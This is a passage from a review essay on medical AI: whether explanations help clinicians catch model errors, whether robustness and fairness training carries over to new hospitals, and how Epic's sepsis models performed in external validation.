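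Ud Din and colleagues left a larger experiment out of their main analysis because people, rather than an AI method, produced its explanations. In 2,760 decisions about mammograms, 92 radiologists relied on wrong AI suggestions just as much with heatmaps as without, and adding numerical descriptions to the heatmaps did not help. The handmade explanations are an advantage for studying whether people catch errors, because the result cannot be due to a flawed attribution method.

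About two-thirds of the studies in the review had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Four studies tested explanations in clinics with real or nearly real patients, and their results conflict. Heatmaps did not change the diagnoses of 45 emergency doctors reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, but a study of narrowed neck arteries at three centres found a significant improvement.

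Averages can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training) to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their model compared parts of each image with parts of training images, much like the networks Rudin recommends. Each participant assessed 65 images without AI, then 65 with the model's estimates, then 65 with estimates and explanations.

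The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, then to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop was not significant, and practice could have contributed to it because everyone saw the explanations last. Some participants did worse with explanations than without. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would find them helpful.

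The study had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The task was also unusual, since sonographers normally measure the fetus rather than estimate its age by eye. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to accept its estimates.

### Fraud analysts and meaningless explanations

Most experiments use simplified tasks or participants who don't do the work for a living. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues instead tested the three professional analysts who reviewed suspicious purchases for a large online retailer (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2024). The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 real transactions under each of seven conditions.

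The measure of success was the share of possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions. It gave more weight to larger purchases and to fraud the analysts missed. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a loss of $300, because it can attract more fraud and lead to penalties from card companies. Declining a legitimate $100 purchase counted as a loss of $80.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
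|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score with TreeInterpreter, another attribution method | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score with LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score with randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score with irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. Explanations did not significantly change how much revenue the analysts lost, and two of the three real methods slowed them down. The random and irrelevant explanations were placebos. The analysts decided about as well with the irrelevant ones, which highlighted details such as the seconds on the transaction's time stamp, as they did with real explanations.

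An earlier study with the same three analysts and explanation methods found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's normal review work. It also counted every mistake as equally costly and did not let analysts refer difficult cases to a colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that such simplifications can make explanations look useful when they are not.

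Their own study has a weakness too, because the analysts saw the placebos last and may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Three analysts are also too few to show how others would respond, although they were the only ones who did this job for the retailer.

### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see a model's actual rule. In four experiments, about 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the weights.

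The model had an obvious flaw. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights were better at anticipating what the simple version of the model would predict. But in three of the four experiments, they corrected its price for the unusual apartment less than participants who could not see the weights did.

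Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the experiment where the weights did no harm, participants had estimated every price before they saw the model. In another experiment, the team told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the model's price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

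These results do not undermine the main argument for readable models. The researchers chose the odd apartments by reading the weights and noticing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They were looking for faults in the whole model, as the doctors were when they found the asthma rule. The participants judged one apartment at a time, knew little about the subject and had no particular reason to suspect a fault. Readable models may therefore help developers and auditors much more than the people who use the predictions.

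### Why people miss the errors

A common theory is that explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the risk score alone. With the placebos, their confidence fell, but their decisions were about as good. They could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this did not help them detect fraud.

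Confidence is probably only part of the answer. Participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study became slightly more confident with explanations (from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale), but they did not trust the model more or rely on it significantly more. People can also believe they understand an explanation when they do not. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output.

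Checking also takes effort, and most checks find nothing. Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of 20 and a doctor needs three minutes to check each answer. The doctor will spend an average of an hour checking for each error they find, even if they catch every error. An explanation that cut each check to 15 seconds would reduce the hour to five minutes. But a heatmap rarely saves that much time, because the doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the highlighted area shows disease.

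People also may not look at an explanation when they need it most. In an eye-tracking experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A doctor who does not already suspect the advice has no reason to study its explanation more closely.

Nicolson and colleagues also point out that heatmaps show which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what the model detected there. A bright patch on the lung could mean that the model detected pneumonia or that it misclassified an old scar as pneumonia. In the Michigan trial, even the maps that highlighted bone did not show that the model was using age. Clinicians had to work out for themselves that bone density changes with age and that the model might be relying on it.

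Finally, people can correct a model only when their own judgment is better than its output, and in hard cases it often isn't. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested doctors on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, the doctors chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time, and the model also performed poorly on such cases. An explanation of how the model reached its recommendation would not tell them which treatment was right.

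### When explanations help

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the AI system and how reliable it is, and those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Most of the experiments with good results either tested the second type or made the AI's answer much easier to check.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues as an example of using explanations to reduce overreliance. In their experiments, people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. However, few medical explanations allow a check as quick and certain as seeing whether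 a path runs through a wall.

The two imaging studies that found a safety benefit both gave clinicians something to compare. One showed them similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped clinicians judge when to trust the AI. These studies had only 16 and 10 participants, and Haag found no general advantage for explanations based on examples. The results justify larger trials but not yet a change in hospital practice.

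Some positive results do not show that people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice in the study was correct, so anything that persuaded participants to follow it would have raised their scores. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested both correct and wrong advice. When a chatbot's answer came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted more of its correct advice but resisted much less of its wrong advice.

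A simple warning may provide some of the protection that people expect from explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) reports that warnings about AI errors made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples for an invented disease, so they had no medical knowledge to draw on. Doctors may respond differently, especially if they see the same warning every day.

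### Flags instead of recommendations

Developers can also change how a model presents its advice without adding an explanation. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to calls about men in a mental health crisis. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said the man was Black or white, and whether it said he was Muslim.

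Some participants got advice from a model that the team had biased to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Some of them saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag if the model had detected a risk of violence, and no flag otherwise. The prediction was the same in both formats, but the flag left the decision to the participant.

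The table shows how the man's race or religion changed the odds that participants would call the police. A value of 1 means no difference.

| | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men compared with others | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Other participants: Black compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
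| Other participants: Muslim men compared with others | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the differences in the column for biased recommendations are statistically significant. If participants called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they called the police for about 40% of Black men in the same situation. Clinicians were no better than other people at resisting the biased recommendations.

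The evidence that flags prevent this bias is stronger for Muslim men than for Black men. Among clinicians, the 95% confidence interval for Black men was 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags. These intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Participants also showed no bias without AI, perhaps because the descriptions stated race and religion openly. A name or a voice might have triggered prejudices that a flag would not remove.

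Flags may also work partly because people ignore them. Non-experts did not significantly follow the flags even when the model was unbiased, so flags would have kept them from benefiting from a good model. The unbiased model's flags raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by 57%, but clinicians did not follow the biased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended police help so often that clinicians stopped taking it seriously. If so, clinicians noticed the fault from the pattern of its advice over several cases, without an explanation of any single prediction.

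## Do robustness and fairness gains carry over to new places?

People often miss a model's faults even when they see explanations, so developers also try to train models with fewer faults. Many methods for training robust and fair models work well on new data from the same source as the training data, but a hospital in another city needs to know whether the improvement will hold there.

### What each method minimizes

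Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, looks for the lowest average loss, while group-robust training looks for the lowest loss on the worst-off group. The best-known group-robust method, GroupDRO, repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
2. Raise the weight of the groups with the highest losses.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss.

A third approach removes group information from the model's representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts an image before it predicts a disease. During training, a second predictor tries to guess the patient's group, such as age or sex, from the same numbers. The objective is

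min (over the model) max (over the group predictor) of L_disease − λ L_group

where each L is a loss and λ sets how much the second one matters. The group predictor gets better at guessing, while the model changes its representation to make guessing harder. If this works, the model can no longer use the group as a shortcut. It may also lose useful information if the disease is more common in one group, so a variant hides the group only among patients with the same diagnosis.

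Adversarial training looks for the lowest loss under the worst small change to each input:

min (over h) of the average of max L(h(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change and ε is its maximum size. If each pixel may change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the model learns not to depend on traces fainter than that. It could still use a bright metal token, and it might stop using faint signs of disease.

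| Method | What it assumes about the new place |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The cases are like the training cases, in the same proportions |
| Group-robust training | The groups are the same, but in any proportions |
| Removal of group information | The model does not need the group to recognize the disease, and the other evidence means the same |
| Adversarial training | Each input differs from familiar ones only by a small change |

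In the scanner-mark example, ordinary training favours the mark over the lungs because the mark gives the right diagnosis on 90% of the first hospital's films, while the lungs give it on 80% of the films in every group. GroupDRO raises the weight of the two groups of 50 films that a model relying on the mark gets wrong. Once all four groups count equally, each of those films counts nine times as much as a film in the two groups of 450. With this weighting, the mark is right only half the time and the lungs are still right 80% of the time, so the best rule is to follow the lungs. Accuracy at the first hospital falls from 90% to 80%, but it stays at 80% wherever the same four groups appear, in any proportions. A model that relies on the mark would be right only 10% of the time at a hospital where the mark is on 10% of pneumonia films and 90% of healthy ones.

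This protection depends on the groups staying the same. If the second hospital's films are blurrier, the lung reader may do worse in all four groups. GroupDRO also does not protect against a second mark that nobody recorded. A large network could memorize all 1,000 films, which would bring the loss to zero in every group and leave GroupDRO nothing to correct. Developers therefore have to limit how closely the network fits its training examples.

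### Fairness in 3,456 X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, the preprint of their 2024 study, tested whether fairness survives a move. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The networks covered every combination of:

- four labels: no finding, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and collapsed lung
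- four ways to group patients: age, race, sex, and race and sex together
- six training methods: ordinary training, resampling to equalize the groups, GroupDRO, two methods that remove group information, and one that averages a network's parameters over the course of training
- 12 settings for each method, each with three random starts

The fairness methods worked on further X-rays from Boston. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts the models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. GroupDRO and removing age information closed this gap with little change in AUROC.

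Among models for the label "no finding", those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps between groups. Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual rates. For age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

The team then tested the models on films from five other collections. Models with higher overall AUROC in Boston usually had higher overall AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across the 16 combinations of label and grouping, the correlation between the models' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three more. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs grouped by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung grouped by race and sex together, which means that the fairest models in Boston tended to be among the less fair ones elsewhere.

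In the other eight combinations, fairness at the original site was a moderate or good guide to fairness elsewhere. The 16 results also overlap because they come from the same collections of X-rays. Only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert from Stanford, recorded race, so the eight combinations that involve race depend on that collection alone.

Yang and colleagues explain the failures with a simple sum:

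gap in the new place = gap at home + change in group A's error rate − change in group B's error rate

One model trained at Stanford wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. When the team tested it on the Boston films, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Fair training reduces only the gap at the original site, not the gap added when error rates rise unequally at a new one.

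A fairness correction can even create a gap at a new hospital. Suppose a model misses 4% of sick men and 16% of sick women at the hospital where it was developed. Developers lower the threshold for women so that the model catches three-quarters of the sick women it would have missed, which brings both rates to 4%. At another hospital, the original model might have missed 10% of sick patients of each sex. If the lower threshold again catches three-quarters of the women who would have been missed, the corrected model misses 10% of sick men and 2.5% of sick women there.

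The study did find a better way to choose a model. The team discarded models with poor overall performance, then compared rules for choosing among the rest using only data from home. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and grouping, the models whose representations held the least group information had smaller fairness gaps, on average, than the models that were fairest at home. Among the training methods, removing group information did best.

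The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but a rank test on 42 pairs of results cannot produce a value that small. The p-values probably come from running the test on resampled data, which would greatly overstate the certainty. The finding is still useful, because a developer can measure group information without data from the new hospital. Removing that information is not always right, however. Sex, for example, affects breast cancer risk, so a model may need it.

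Fairness methods have also held up in some tests on census data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on Californians, chose settings with data from three other states, and tested the models in 11 more. The paper's method, STABLE, kept unfairness closest to the target level in the worst state, and was as accurate as the other methods or more so. One of those methods, Shifty, was furthest from the target and lost much more accuracy.

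In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), a method trained only on Californians had the best fairness score for race in all eight test states. But it did poorly on fairness by sex in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where public health coverage rates were very different. Both papers tested their authors' own methods. Also, states whose residents answer the same census questions probably differ less than hospitals with different scanners.

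### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a set of tests in which models train on images from some sources and are tested on images from another. They found that ordinary training, with carefully chosen settings, did about as well as methods designed for such changes. Earlier comparisons may have favoured new methods by tuning them more carefully than ordinary training. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) still concluded that no method had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

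Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, gave a reason to think that special methods might be unnecessary. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each model's accuracy on data from home with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. On several image tasks, the results lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy at home gets about 69% elsewhere, and one with 97.7% gets about 93%. The second model is more accurate in both places and loses fewer percentage points.

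On the stretched scale, home accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new images when 219 models moved from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to a new version of it. It explained 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from different years. More training data, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but not off it. To show that a robustness method does more than raise accuracy in general, researchers therefore need evidence that its models lie above the line.

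The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not hold for the one hospital task that Miller and colleagues examined, finding breast cancer in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from a new one. The hospitals stained and photographed tissue differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, though artificially varying the training images reduced it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data do worse on new data.

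### Patients hidden in the average

The line describes average accuracy, which can rise even as accuracy falls for some patients. Suppose a second hospital has 600 ordinary films and 400 unusual ones.

| | Accuracy at home | 600 ordinary films | 400 unusual films | All 1,000 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 78% | 75% | 76.8% |
| Model B | 90% | 92% | 65% | 81.2% |

Model B has the higher average in both places, but it makes 40 more mistakes on the unusual films.

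Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such cases. It works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on data from home and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which examples from the new source each model gets right.
3. Choose a subset size, and search for the subset of that size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy at home.
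4. Check the result with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Task | Examples from the new source | Largest subset where the relation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any abnormality | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Abusive online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Breast cancer tissue, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
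| Objects in photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Breast cancer tissue, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Animals at another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the films and −0.60 in the subset. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or with some conditions of the lining around the lungs.

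In step 4, the reversal also appeared in models the search had not used, including models with a different architecture. This answers much of the objection that a search through so many examples will always find some that fit. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the subsets the search found were not simply the hardest cases.

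Wrong labels could still explain part of the result. A good model's answer will usually differ from a wrong label and be counted as a mistake, while a poor model's answer will more often match it by chance. The near-zero correlation on the hardest examples is evidence against purely random label errors. But labels for large X-ray collections are often extracted from doctors' reports by software, and the software's errors may follow a pattern.

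The size of a subset is also a poor guide to how much harm occurs there. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 means that accuracy on the original data explains only 9% of the variation in models' accuracy on the subset. The model with the best average might be only slightly less accurate than the others there.

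The two sides mostly address different questions. A hospital that wants the highest average accuracy can usually start with the model that performs best where it was developed, though the tissue-image results show that it still has to check that choice. A hospital that wants to protect particular patients cannot rely on that ranking. In Yang and colleagues' X-ray models, too, overall performance carried over to new places but fairness often did not.

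Averages can also hide what robust training achieves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for one rule that is best for every training source. In the training texts, a cue about actors correlated with the label, so a model could use it as a shortcut.

| Test texts | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 75.9% | 71.6% |
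| Shortcut points to the right label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Shortcut points to the wrong label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

If the three kinds of text are equally common, ordinary training is more accurate than IRM, at 73.4% to 70.4%, but IRM is almost ten points better when the shortcut misleads. A developer who chose by average accuracy would also set IRM's penalty too low to protect well against a misleading shortcut. Strengthening the penalty reduced the accuracy lost to such a shortcut from 14.6 points to 6.1, but lowered overall accuracy from 74.5% to 72.6%.

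Some methods are meant to predict a model's accuracy on a hospital's own patients without anyone labelling films, for example from how confident the model is. Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked on artificially corrupted images, but they generally failed on natural changes, which are the kind a hospital faces.

### Trade-offs in tables of data

The downsides of robust training are easier to see in tables, because they often have columns that identify the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) compares dozens of methods on tasks such as predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each group combines a personal attribute with the true answer, so one group might be women who earn more than $50,000.

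Methods that were not given the groups often raised worst-group accuracy slightly but lowered average accuracy. One of them, JTT, trains a model twice, and the second time gives more weight to the examples the model got wrong the first time. On five datasets, its worst-group accuracy was 2.5 points higher than with ordinary training, and its average accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

Robustness and fairness gains could disappear in a new place. The table shows averages over three tests within Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, and over three in which a model trained in one of these states was tested in another. CVaR-DRO trains on the examples with the highest losses, and LSR gives more weight to unusual examples.

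| Method | Same state: average | Same state: worst group | New state: average | New state: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.9% | 63.7% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| CVaR-DRO, groups unknown | 76.1% | 66.4% | 73.6% | 60.9% |
| LSR, groups unknown | 76.7% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| GroupDRO, groups known | 79.8% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 76.0% |

CVaR-DRO raised worst-group accuracy in the state where it was trained but lowered it in a new state. In new states, eight of the 11 older robust methods that were not given group labels had both lower average accuracy and lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. GroupDRO kept nearly all of its large gain. The new states had the same groups in different proportions, which is close to what GroupDRO assumes.

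The averages in the table give every group equal weight, regardless of size. GroupDRO could therefore raise this average and still make more mistakes overall if it did slightly worse on the largest groups. The results for CVaR-DRO and LSR come from an earlier study, so some of the differences may reflect how the two teams trained their models.

Kim and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need recorded groups. They start with TabPFN, a large model pretrained on many tables, estimate the groups by clustering similar people, and then use GroupDRO to adjust only 0.016% of the model's parameters. In new states, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.3%, and average accuracy rose slightly.

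When a model was moved from Massachusetts to Michigan, worst-group accuracy fell from 71.9% to 66.4%. The same method reached 76.4% when it used the true groups instead of the clusters, which had probably missed the groups that mattered in Michigan.

### Robots in a changed room

Robot control is a harder test because a robot has to keep acting while conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot control models on simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It changed some conditions, such as the camera angle, before the robot started, and others, such as the target's position, while the robot was working.

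The models succeeded in 64% to 98% of attempts under normal conditions. Changes made before the task began cut success by an average of 32 percentage points, and changes made during the task cut it by 26.5. Some models still reached for an object after the researchers had removed it, or moved almost the same way when the instruction was meaningless.

Two of the models came from methods designed for robustness, but their performance fell slightly more than average. Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT allow a closer comparison, one trained on the original tasks and the other partly on data from an earlier robustness benchmark. The first succeeded 59.3% of the time when changes were made before the task and 64.3% when they were made during it. The second succeeded 59.2% and 63.8% of the time, so training on one set of changes evidently did not prepare the model for another.

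### Have larger models narrowed the loss?

Larger models trained on broader data usually do better in new places, but often because they do better everywhere. CLIP's success with sketches and unusual photographs is the best-known sign that a model can improve in new settings by more than its general accuracy would predict. Miller and colleagues found mixed results for models first trained on ImageNet. When these models classified animals in photographs, the relationship between their accuracy on familiar cameras and on new ones differed from that of models trained only on the animal pictures. On satellite images, the relationship between familiar and new accuracy was the same as for other models. On breast cancer tissue, accuracy at a new hospital remained just as hard to predict.

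*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine large pretrained models on three tasks with tabular data. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on out-of-distribution data. The drop was smallest when models trained on voters elsewhere in the US predicted turnout in the South, and largest when models predicted high lead levels in children from households at a different poverty level. The models that did best on in-distribution data also tended to do best on out-of-distribution data, which is consistent with the line.

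Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables raises scores without shrinking the drop. That conclusion is doubtful because they count Google's TabFM among the models trained on real tables but describe its training data as synthetic. TabPFN makes up most of the "real data" category, and Kim and colleagues describe it as trained on synthetic tables too.

The income predictions suggest that, for groups a model serves badly, scale helps much less than knowing which groups to protect. In new states, a small network with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%. TabPFN, a much larger pretrained model, reached 64.2% without any adjustment. Using the recorded groups raised the small network's worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

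Salaudeen and colleagues found one result for images that favours broader training. They tested models trained on images and text together, without special training for the tasks. On the subsets where the relation had reversed for other models, these models' accuracy still rose with their accuracy at home, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. They warn against reading this as robustness, because either the home data were also new to these models or the models may already have seen both sets of images.

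Large models can still rely on misleading shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 photographs with misleading details, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking. None of the 15 models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3, answered more than 37.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The photographs came from questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong, so low scores were likely. But on new artificial images with the same kinds of misleading detail, the best model still scored 51%, compared with 82% on ordinary questions. Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, which may do better.

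The experiment also gives some support to training against shortcuts. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on artificial images with some shortcuts and tested it on photographs with others. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so what it learned carried over to shortcuts it had not seen in training. Its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, perhaps because many of the associations it had learned to ignore are usually right.

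## What went wrong in deployed systems, and could the tools have caught it?

An experiment can test one requirement at a time, from a faithful explanation to the right target, but a deployed system must meet all of them at once. Sepsis prediction, care allocation, welfare checks and face recognition are documented well enough to show which requirements were not met.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

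Sepsis is easier to treat early, so hospitals want software that detects it before their staff do. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model.

Researchers at Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalizations, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The study measured predictions rather than deaths or delays, so it does not show how many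 patients the model harmed.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the problem to the labels. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and the model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, and the patient's score jumps at 10:05, a lenient test counts this as a correct prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

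The Michigan team excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Some of the drop from Epic's figures therefore comes from a harder test rather than the change of hospital. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought it did not use the definition of sepsis that matters to patients.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to cast a wide net, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases and leave the AUROC unchanged.

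Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported that it caught only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. Since 183 is about 7% of all the sepsis patients in the study, Epic and the researchers were probably describing the same people. Whether 183 extra patients justify thousands of false alarms depends on how much staff time each alarm takes and how much earlier treatment helps.

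An explanation might have exposed this fault. The model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, much like the readable models Rudin recommends. The researchers objected that the model was proprietary, but Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into it. A doctor who saw antibiotics among the factors could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or just reflecting what staff had already begun to treat. If Epic's description is right, hospitals had the information they needed, but few acted on it. Group-robust training would have helped much less, because it would have learned from the same billing codes in every group.

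### How Epic's other models performed

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 external validation studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. None of the five models with more than one study had a pooled average AUROC above 0.79.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside tests | Studies |
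|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within months or a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Admission from the emergency department | Not given | 0.84 | 1 |

The models for deterioration and for death in intensive care did almost as well in outside tests as Epic had reported, so a large drop is not inevitable. Some of the larger drops may be due to which patients the studies included, since it is harder to rank patients by risk when nearly all of them are seriously ill. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life model covered only cancer patients and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered people aged 65 or over and found 0.82.

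Nine of the 11 results in the sepsis average come from a single network of hospitals, and the other two come from Michigan. Within the network, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have predicted its own result from the average. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run such models without showing staff the alerts.

According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of these studies tested its first-generation models and pointed to its second sepsis model, released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new model combines many decision trees, learns from each hospital's own records, and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

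*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same visits. Epic achieved this improvement even though the new model is harder to interpret than the old one. Because Epic changed the labels, the algorithm and the local training together, the study cannot show which change mattered most.

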